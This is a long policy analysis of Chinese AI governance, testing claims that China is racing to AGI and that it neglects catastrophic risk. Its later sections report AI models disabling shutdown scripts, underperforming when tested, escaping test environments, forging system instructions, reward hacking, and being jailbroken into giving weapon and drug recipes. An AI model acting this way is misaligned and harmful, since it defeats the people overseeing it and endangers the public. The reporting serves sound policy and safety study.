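CnAISDA is better evidence for bargaining. The agencies argued for months, missed the meeting that prompted the effort and then settled on a form that let the main institutions keep their independence. Still, the leadership may not have cared enough to intervene. The goal the Central Committee set in July 2024 is a fairer test because it came from the leadership itself. Almost two years later, Asia Society found that Beijing still had no clearly empowered body to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Lieberthal and Oksenberg's account would predict such a delay.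 But the goal was vague, the Central Committee's plans covered five years, and the leadership's first priority was economic growth, so Xi may have wanted the delay.

Asia Society combines the two views by calling the system "fragmented by design". It argues that since the 2022 Party Congress Xi has balanced senior leaders' responsibilities rather than put one of them in charge of all of AI. Divided subordinates check one another and need Xi to settle their disputes, so fragmentation could make him stronger. This is plausible, but it is hard to show that the fragmentation was designed. Ding's formal authority over the NDRC and He's personal network there could be a deliberate balance or a result of He's promotion.

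The evidence suggests that who decides on AI in China depends on the type of decision. Top leaders can quickly change the balance between growth and control, while agencies compete over who carries out the policy and how. An order to halt a training run would probably come from top leaders and could come quickly. Checking that the company had obeyed would require an agency with the technical staff and authority to inspect it, and as of mid-2026 China had not decided which agency that would be.

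## Testing the claim that China is racing to AGI

If Beijing would never want to halt a Chinese training run, it hardly matters which agency could. People who are sure it never would usually believe the race claim, that China is competing with the United States to be first to AGI or to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The strong version adds that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over all rivals.

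### From a sales pitch to a national strategy

In 2017, the year of the State Council's AI plan, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. The New Yorker reported this, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and one official later concluded Altman's claim was only a sales pitch. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI strategy, wrote in The Wire China that they still saw no sign of a major Chinese investment of that kind.

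Other companies also warned about China, but their warnings were about products and weapons and didn't depend on AGI. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

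The AGI version drew on the field's own ideas. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo points out that Nick Bostrom wrote about decisive strategic advantage long before ChatGPT and did not connect it to great-power rivalry. After ChatGPT, people in Washington combined that idea with the ideas that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. If all three ideas are true, the United States has to keep China from reaching AGI first.

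Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case at length in his June 2024 essays, "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He expected AI systems to then take over AI research and improve themselves so quickly that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He therefore argued that the United States should stay well ahead and spend part of its lead on safety. Once it was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on the technology.

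Aschenbrenner's own claim about China was more careful than the version people now repeat. He wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI", which puts the Chinese race in the future. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object to his plan because he seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and that Washington would then care about safety. Shortly after publishing the essays, he started a hedge fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. This gives him a stake in the build-out he recommended, although it doesn't make his argument wrong.

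In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, to which Jeffrey Ding had testified five years earlier, recommended that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, although nobody had found the Chinese project that Altman described.

By then the race claim was also a standard argument against regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." OpenAI's comments to the White House on its AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, to support requests ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules.

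None of this settles whether China is racing, because a claim can be useful to lobbyists and still be true. Transformer isn't neutral either, since its article draws on a paper that its reporter and its editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, the best-known critic of the race claim. On the other hand, Transformer's main funder also funded two of the think tanks that the article lists among those who shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

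*AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario from 2025, depicts a race to AGI or superintelligence between the United States and China, with stand-ins for OpenAI and DeepSeek. Triolo agrees with another critic, Jack Wiseman, that it assumes leaders would be "extremely cavalier" about the strategic balance. The scenario can help readers think through what a race might lead to, but it is not evidence that one is under way, because it assumes a race from the start.

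Since 2025, people in Washington have often used "race" to mean competition for the global AI market, not a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning means the world runs on American technology instead of China's. China is plainly competing for that market, so a speaker can show that it is and leave the audience believing that China is racing to AGI.

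The claim about AGI combines four claims that need separate evidence:

- China's leaders think AGI is near and would be decisive.
- The state is concentrating money and chips on building it.
- Chinese companies are trying to build it.
- China would carry on if the United States slowed down.

### What China's leaders appear to believe

The AI+ initiative of 2025 is China's most comprehensive plan for AI, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it focuses on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. Its most urgent aims are to boost growth and cope with demographic change. Matt Sheehan told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead, and that AI+ fits how the Party already thought about AI six years ago.

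The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, so the plan may not be referring to AGI. Even if it is, exploring several paths is a research aim without a deadline or a chosen method. In the passage on AI that the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts* quotes, the plan is far more emphatic about expanding AI+, which it predicts will help bring about a revolutionary leap in productivity.

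Writers close to the leadership use similar language. In the *People's Daily*, the planning agency, the NDRC, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In *Red Flag Manuscripts*, Yang Jianlei (2026) calls AI a "production tool", says it is neither digital life nor an all-powerful black box, and warns that confusion on this point could lead to strategic misjudgement. He also wants China to stop imitating the West's reliance on piling up computing power and electricity. This argument is convenient for a country that can't buy enough advanced chips. Yang is also only one scholar, so his article shows little more than what is acceptable in a Party journal.

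Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers are unconvinced that AGI is imminent. They see today's methods as a promising step, but probably not enough to get there. Graham Webster, one of the analysts who translated and interpreted the 2017 plan, told Transformer that most Chinese discussion lacks the "epic, messianic narrative" in which one laboratory carries humanity into a new era. In *China's AI Strategy*, Renmin University professor Di Dongsheng likens the American pursuit of superintelligence to the Daoist quest for immortality and contrasts it with China's practical "AI plus" path. Di often meets officials from the NDRC and several ministries, so he probably knows how they talk.

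These sources make it unlikely that Beijing's strategy up to 2025 rested on a belief in imminent AGI. They provide less evidence about whether leaders think AI will be decisive. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, introducing Di's essay, calls Xi's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems "no less messianic" than the American faith in superintelligence. The comparison with the steam engine is also ambitious, since the countries that industrialised first dominated much of the world for a century. A government can seek lasting superiority through AI without expecting a single breakthrough to deliver it.

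Superintelligence became a more common subject in the Chinese media during 2026. In January the People's Daily (2026) published an interview with Zeng Yi, who leads Beijing's AI safety institute, about why superintelligence was attracting attention worldwide. In September the website of the state newspaper Guangming Daily carried a Global Times report about Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated by Cowhig, 2026). On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, although some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of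 policy.

This is evidence that the idea of runaway self-improvement has reached the top of the Party's press, but it doesn't show what the leaders conclude from it. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion might want to reach it first, as Aschenbrenner did, or to stop anyone from reaching it. *Qiushi* wrote about a danger to humanity but did not call for slowing down. The first claim was weak in 2025 but harder to dismiss by the end of 2026.

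### Where the state puts its money and chips

A crash programme on the American model would require Beijing to concentrate a large share of the country's best chips on one or a few training runs. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise computing power. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke instead describe policies to supply more computing power and data to companies of all sizes. Chips used for a single AGI project would be unavailable to the factories and hospitals that AI+ is meant to reach.

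Local governments have scattered the effort further. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes that Xi has questioned whether every province needs to develop "the same few things", including AI and computing power, and that the NDRC has promised to prevent disorderly competition. This shows that resources are dispersed and that Xi dislikes it. One remedy would be to concentrate them. Yang recommends the "new whole-nation system", which directs resources at a few key technologies, to avoid duplication and support risky basic research. China therefore has an accepted doctrine for a crash programme, though it doesn't seem to have applied it to AGI.

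The missing data centre is weaker evidence against a race if Chinese scientists expect to reach AGI by another route. Zhu Songchun, who leads the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He thinks AGI needs a body to act in the physical world, as does Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. An AGI programme built on their ideas might look like robotics research spread over many laboratories, and an analyst who only counted chips would miss it. Beijing has a modest programme of this kind, but it would threaten the American lead only if Zhu and Yao, rather than the American companies, are right about how to reach AGI.

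China's openness with its AI models also suggests that it may not be racing to AGI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have released leading models that anyone can download, and the government has encouraged them. A state that expected the best model to bring lasting dominance would be foolish to give it away. Rendall and colleagues similarly see none of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But China may be becoming less open. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits would not prove that Beijing had begun to race, because they could also be meant to prevent misuse or as a bargaining move.

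### What Chinese companies want and can afford

The third claim has the best evidence in its favour. Alibaba's chief executive has said that AGI is the company's primary objective. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of all its departments and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, and that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) plans to spend the proceeds of its domestic share listing on developing AGI. Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Martin Chorzempa called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms were serious about AGI, but his view now seems less unusual.

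Chinese founders, like those in California, have reasons to exaggerate, since promising AGI makes it easier to attract investors and engineers. The companies' budgets are a better guide to how fast they can go. When Transformer compared Zhipu with OpenAI, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its initial public offering, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

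The comparison between Zhipu and OpenAI overstates the difference, because Zhipu is a start-up and OpenAI is the best-funded company in the industry. Alibaba can pay for data centres with money from its other businesses. Lower salaries also mean that a dollar buys more research in Beijing than in San Francisco. Still, everyone in China has fewer advanced chips to work with, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia argues that it therefore wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", which Kyle Chan lists as efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines.

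The companies may also mean something less extreme by AGI. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they expect a very useful product rather than a weapon that ends all competition. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", which could support that reading or show how quickly people are getting used to the subject.

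Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with much less money than their American rivals, under a government that mostly wants them to make AI useful. That does not make them instruments of a state project. Thorbecke thinks ruthless domestic competition has driven Chinese AI more than industrial policy has.

### The capability gap

Even without a state programme, Chinese companies could matter a great deal if they were close enough behind American ones. In May 2025 the threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) estimated that Chinese generative models were three to six months behind American models. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described the excitement over Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open model said to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out by itself). Just over a week later, UnHerd (2026)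 accepted that a Zhipu model rivalled the best American systems at finding security bugs, but said that Chinese models still lagged in autonomous operation.

The two outlets disagree about the ability that matters most for automating AI research, and neither measured it. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI development at GovAI, relies instead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. She writes that the index has consistently shown China nowhere close to catching up, and that Chinese models are always months behind. In September 2026, Chan described Chinese models as nearly as powerful as American ones. Both can be true, because a model can be months behind and still do most of what customers want.

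Whether a gap of months is small depends on how one expects AI to progress. If progress continues at its present pace, the country in second place stays there and nobody gains lasting dominance. If AI systems soon take over AI research, a few months might be decisive, and those who agree with Aschenbrenner would be right to worry about a rival so close behind. In his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh grants that AI could plausibly let a leader make its advantage permanent at some point, but he disputes the belief that China is already trying to do this.

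A narrow gap is also poor evidence of intent, because a company that improves on others' published methods can stay a few months behind the leader without any plan to overtake. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues separately that officials should judge Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. It found that some could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations, which is a good reason to worry about Chinese models whether or not anyone in China is pursuing AGI.

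### If the United States slowed down

In his September essay, Dario Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects linked to the Communist Party would pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and she suspects that for most of them no lead would be large enough.

She goes through the advantages that are supposed to let China overtake:

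- Talent: of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- Electricity: China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips.
- Data: Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries begin by training on much the same, mostly Western, internet.

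Qian concludes that advanced chips and memory are the binding constraint on China, and that an American slowdown wouldn't relieve it. This is a strong reply to the fear that China would overtake the United States during a short pause, but a weaker one for a pause of several years, because China could improve its own chips in that time.

Her argument is about what China could do, but the fourth claim is also about what it would choose to do. China would almost certainly go on using and improving AI. In July 2026, after the hack of Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that loss of control was increasingly seen as a real risk, but that refusing to develop or use AI was never the answer. Zhong blamed the American habit of leaving AI to the market. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagined Xi telling Trump much the same thing, that if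 he was worried about American AI, he should do something about it. This is a columnist's guess, though it fits Zhong's tone.

Chinese companies might keep improving their AI during an American pause without pushing past the point where the Americans stopped. Yang admits that China has long been better at "follow-style" innovation, in which its engineers refine approaches that others pioneered. If so, Chinese companies might reach the American frontier within months of a pause and then slow down, because they would have nobody left to follow. But Zhipu's plan for a self-training model suggests that at least one company would try to go further.

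*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles, depending on how capable China believes it is compared with other countries and on the state of its economy. When ChatGPT made China's leaders feel behind, they relaxed their draft rules. If an American pause made them feel level or ahead, this pattern suggests they would tighten control. But the pattern comes from a few years in which the rules mostly concerned content and growth, and China has never led the world in AI.

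Nobody has tested the fourth claim, because Washington has not offered to slow down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the only specific point came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that humans must stay involved in military decisions, and it appeared in no written statement. Keeping humans involved in those decisions would not require either country to train smaller models.

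### What official silence is worth

Much of the sceptics' case relies on what Chinese documents don't mention. A government with a secret AGI project wouldn't mention it either, so the omission is weaker evidence than it seems.

An example with invented numbers shows how much less. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% belief that China has a hidden state AGI project. She thinks official documents would be silent about it 70% of the time if it existed, and that they would contain no hint of one 95% of the time if it didn't. Out of 1,000 imaginary cases, 300 have a project, and the documents are silent in 210 of them. The other 700 have no project, and the documents are silent in 665. Silence therefore occurs in 875 cases, of which 210 have a project:

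210 ÷ 875 = 24%

Reading all those documents has moved her from 30% to 24%. Reading more of them won't help much, because the same officials approve many of the texts. If they wanted to keep a project out of AI+, they would keep it out of the Five-Year Plan as well.

Physical evidence can change the estimate more. Suppose she also learns that nobody has detected a large concentration of chips, and she thinks this would happen in 30% of the cases with a project and 95% of those without (these numbers are also invented). About 63 of the 210 cases with a project remain, along with 632 of the 665 without, so her estimate falls to 9%. If China were good at hiding data centres, so that a project escaped notice 60% of the time, the estimate would be about 17%. For testing the race claim, an analyst who can track chip purchases and power connections may be more useful than another reader of Party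 journals.

Someone who takes the race claim seriously could accept every finding so far and still be worried, on the grounds that what Beijing believed in 2025 is a poor guide to what it will believe in 2027. The founders of China's leading AI companies say that they want AGI, and their models are months behind the best in the world. The Party has the doctrine and the authority to pool chips and engineers, and it reversed its approach to AI within months of ChatGPT's release. If the leaders changed their minds, they would have no reason to announce it, and foreigners might learn of a new programme only after it had been running for some time.

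This is a good argument for watching closely and for distrusting old assessments. It doesn't support Altman's 2017 claim, or anyone's claim today, that a state-led race is already under way. Even if China's leaders changed their minds, a crash programme would start well behind in chips, the resource that American companies consider most important.

### Whether the claim could make itself true

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race claim a dangerous fiction partly because he thinks it could become fact. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he describes the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If Americans believe it, he argues, they will speed up, do less on safety and try to hold China back. China's leaders will see this and conclude that AGI must be decisive, or at least that they can't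 risk letting the United States have it alone, and they will start racing to build it.

The American half of this sequence has largely happened. Washington restricted chip exports in 2022, and the first line of its 2025 AI Action Plan describes a race for global dominance. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200, which is odd for a country in a race for survival.

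There is also some evidence that the message reaches China. Triolo is sure that officials in Beijing know about the theory of decisive strategic advantage, but doubts they have thought through what it implies. At a meeting at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. Di tells his Chinese readers that Americans hope to win the strategic competition by reaching the "singularity" first.

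The last premise, that Beijing would start racing because of what Americans say, is the weak one. Americans have been warning of a Chinese AGI project since 2017, and the sceptics themselves hold that China still isn't racing nine years later. If claims of a race can cause one, the sceptics need to explain why they haven't. They could answer that American policy has been too inconsistent to convince Beijing, or that the danger begins only when AGI looks close. Triolo instead writes as though the claims had already started a race.

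The clearest change in Chinese AI policy so far followed the release of ChatGPT. It alarmed China's leaders because it worked, and they would probably have reacted the same way if no American had ever mentioned a race. An American system that visibly automated AI research could alarm them far more, whatever the White House said. Talking less about a race would still have little downside and might help the guardrail advocates in Shanghai, but on its own it wouldn't remove the main reason Beijing might start one.

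American talk of a race doesn't always affect Chinese readers as expected either. Yu Huashen (2026) summarised "Situational Awareness" in an August column for the financial site Sina, including its forecasts of AGI by the end of the decade and of technological competition between states. But the column's headline was about risks to human survival, and its text began with the Oxford definition of existential risk.

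## Testing the claim that China neglects catastrophic AI risk

Even if China isn't racing to AGI, it could cause a catastrophe by being careless. A Chinese company might release a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, or fail to notice an AI system copying itself beyond the company's control. Some people say that China's government and companies neglect such dangers, while others say that China does more about them than any other country.

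ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes how both claims circulate. The first is that Chinese people are techno-optimists and the Party sees talk of doom as Western paranoia or a ploy to hold China back. The second gains followers once or twice a year, when Xi gives a speech about controlling AI or China launches an international initiative. In late 2025, Nature published an opinion piece titled "China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage". *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, published in the China Media Project's newsletter Lingua Sinica, responded to it.

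Speeches can't settle whether China neglects catastrophic AI risk or is ahead of the United States in addressing it. It would help more to know how much Chinese scientists publish on the risk, what the law requires companies to do about it, what companies test for, whether anyone checks, and how much funding there is. China would do badly on all five measures if it neglected the risk, and better than the United States if it were ahead.

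### What Chinese scientists publish

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (spring 2024 edition) reports that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety (the safety of the most advanced models) over the previous six months. Eleven key research groups had written a substantial portion of them. The papers' subjects included the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests of whether language models seek power.

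Concordia AI released the latest edition of the series in July 2026. It also maintains a database of Chinese papers on frontier safety, and ChinaTalk reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about one in ten of those papers.

Ninety papers in half a year refute the claim that Chinese scientists ignore the subject. They don't show that China is ahead, which would require a count of American papers made by the same rules. Applying those rules takes a lot of judgement. For example, Concordia lists "unlearning" as a topic, which means making a trained model forget something. A researcher could use the same method to remove knowledge of pathogens, someone's home address or the history of a banned protest, and whoever compiles the database has to decide which of these papers are about frontier safety.

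### From content security to loss of control

China's first broad rules on generative AI, the CAC's Interim Measures of August 2023, cover public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Developers of these services must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that a developer must show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. Whether a model needs review depends on its possible influence on the public, not on how dangerous its abilities are.

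The standard that fills in the details took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. No group is devoted to weapons or loss of control. The standard is officially only "recommended", but according to the China Media Project, companies must meet the CAC's standards to launch legally, which would make it mandatory in practice.

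Catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents. TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first version already mentioned weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Version 2.0, published in 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also acknowledges that models inevitably absorb knowledge with both civilian and military uses during training, and warns about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

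The Carnegie Endowment thought version 2.0 might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* was more cautious, noting that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI and was using TC260's annual updates to keep its influence.

A year later there is some support for both. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more concrete about loss of control. It describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that deliberately did worse after noticing they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example presumably refers to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But the framework calls innovation and development the "first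 priority", and on catastrophic risk its opening principles promise only to study norms that everyone could agree on.

China is starting to introduce binding rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's Brian Tse said would be the first in the world.

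It is still unclear what the mandatory standard will contain. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a TC260 report on agents that is mostly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. It also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, so the mandatory standard could cover loss of control in the stronger sense. If the standard requires tests for that, the claim that China neglects catastrophic AI risk will be much harder to defend.

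### Planning for an AI emergency

China has also added AI to its plans for national emergencies. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, meaning events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. That inference is a bit generous, because the list also includes network data security, and most data breaches cause no deaths.

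TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI, issued in September 2025, are more practical. They sort incidents, including cyberattacks that use AI and back doors in models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also guide companies on the four phases that Chinese law uses for floods and epidemics: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

The guidelines also tell companies to invest in preparation before anything goes wrong. But Zhang and colleagues consider China's measures for reducing catastrophic risk during research and development underdeveloped. They propose that regulators require developers to test for dangerous abilities at set intervals and commit in advance to what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Several American companies already have policies of this kind. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a voluntary template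 for such policies in China, with "yellow lines" that trigger extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt further development or release.

### Why the categories don't match

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and it covers so much that anyone counting Chinese rules or papers on "AI safety" has to decide what to include. TC260's version 3.0, for example, lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A Chinese paper on how to do without Nvidia's chips could therefore count as AI safety work in China, though it wouldn't in Britain.

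The meaning of "loss of control" varies just as much. In early 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and CNCERT, China's cyber emergency team, warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails. Zhang and colleagues call this a limited but real case of an AI system departing from what its user wanted. It is very different from an AI system that nobody can switch off, but a search for "loss of control" in Chinese documents would find both.

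Test results also depend on the category used. In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, reported on tests of 15 models that write code. Zhang and colleagues say it rated two of them high risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, apparently describing the same tests, says most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Both could be right if most of the models fell just below the high-risk grade, though the first summary sounds more reassuring.

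The choice of category even affects which country ranks higher. China has many more national AI rules than the United States, which has no comprehensive federal law on AI. But a California law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals specifically with catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting their models' dangerous abilities, though each company writes its own. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. In China, a state body reviews each public model before launch, but mostly for other risks.

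### What companies test and publish

Many Chinese developers have promised to do safety tests, but few have published the results. Seventeen signed the safety pledge of December 2024, and five more joined an updated version in July 2025 that mentions the abuse of AI in "frontier fields". Only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations, according to a Concordia survey cited by Zhang and colleagues.

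A newer count by the research firm SemiAnalysis looks much worse. It covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* in The Indian Express.

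The two figures, 23% of developers and 3.6% of releases, are compatible because they have different denominators. Nine companies with 857 releases average about 95 each, so the total must include many minor versions. A company that released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest would count as a developer that publishes results, but would score only 12.5% by release. Companies with only a few big launches a year do better on this measure even if they do no more testing. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the 3.6% can't show how far behind China is.

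SemiAnalysis counted tests for toxic language and privacy as safety results, so some of the 31 may have nothing to do with catastrophes. It also looked for tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and found no major developer that had published all three for a leading Chinese text model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for at least some of their major launches.

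Companies can also run tests without publishing them, so published tests show only the minimum amount of testing. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. Outsiders can't check unpublished tests, though, and regulators and rivals can't learn from them.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 allow a fairer comparison, since Chinese and Western companies made the same promise. Twenty developers agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) did so. Eight of the 20 broke the promise altogether, including at least five that weren't Chinese. Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that its commitments will last. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

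The Future of Life Institute also grades companies from different countries by the same criteria. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, put three American companies well ahead of a second group made up of xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France, which came last. The grades reward disclosure, which probably hurts Chinese developers that test in private. Still, they suggest that only the best American companies are clearly ahead of the Chinese ones.

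Chinese companies have been more open about how their agents misbehave. In 2026 several described agents that cheated in training or tests by looking for answers outside the task, behaviour researchers call reward hacking. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviewed their technical papers and found DeepSeek the most forthcoming. The company admitted that a model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub by a roundabout route after being denied access, had tried to forge official system instructions and had brought down internal systems. MiniMax discussed reward hacking in mathematical proof-writing but said nothing about whether its agents had tried to leave their test environments.

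Reports conflict on whether any Chinese model has broken out of a secure test. Colville wrote that no company or outside tester had produced evidence of it. A Reuters report carried by The Standard said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. Colville specifies a "properly configured" environment, so the disagreement may be about how well the British one was set up.

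Companies' safety practices also seem to be changing quickly. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and restrictions on using Kimi for cyberattacks. An evaluation from 2025 may already be out of date for these companies.

### Who checks, and who pays

There is good evidence that China enforces its content rules, but much less evidence that it enforces anything aimed at catastrophic misuse. DeepSeek's chatbot had sidestepped the China Media Project's question about Uyghur culture. Later in 2025, the project's researchers used a simple trick in English to get a DeepSeek model to give them what they called accurate instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and the explosive Semtex. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max also gave them recipes. The trick had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, but OpenAI had since blocked it, and the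 company closed the researchers' accounts after a single attempt.

A figure in DeepSeek's own papers supports the same conclusion. On one measure, people could get past its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate risk control system had solved the problem, but Lingua Sinica describes the results of tests on the company's own website as "hardly encouraging". The comparison with the Uyghur question is slightly unfair, because that question was asked plainly, while getting the recipes required a trick. The gap between DeepSeek and Alibaba also shows that Chinese rules don't produce the same level of safety at every company.

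Chinese regulators can act quickly. Soon after the AI agent OpenClaw became popular, they restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, citing data security. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the Ministry of State Security also published a guide to using the agent safely, which became a topic with more than a million views on a Chinese social network. The restrictions show that regulators can control what state bodies install, which is much easier than checking what a private company is training.

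The measurable gap in spending is very large, but the figures cover only part of the money. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations for all causes in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropy for AI safety amounts to $250–600 million a year, while independent safety work in China has "basically no money". Chinese law places charity under the Party's leadership, and foreign non-profits must register with the authorities or work through an approved Chinese partner. Even a rich Chinese donor who was very worried about AI would find it hard to fund an independent institute.

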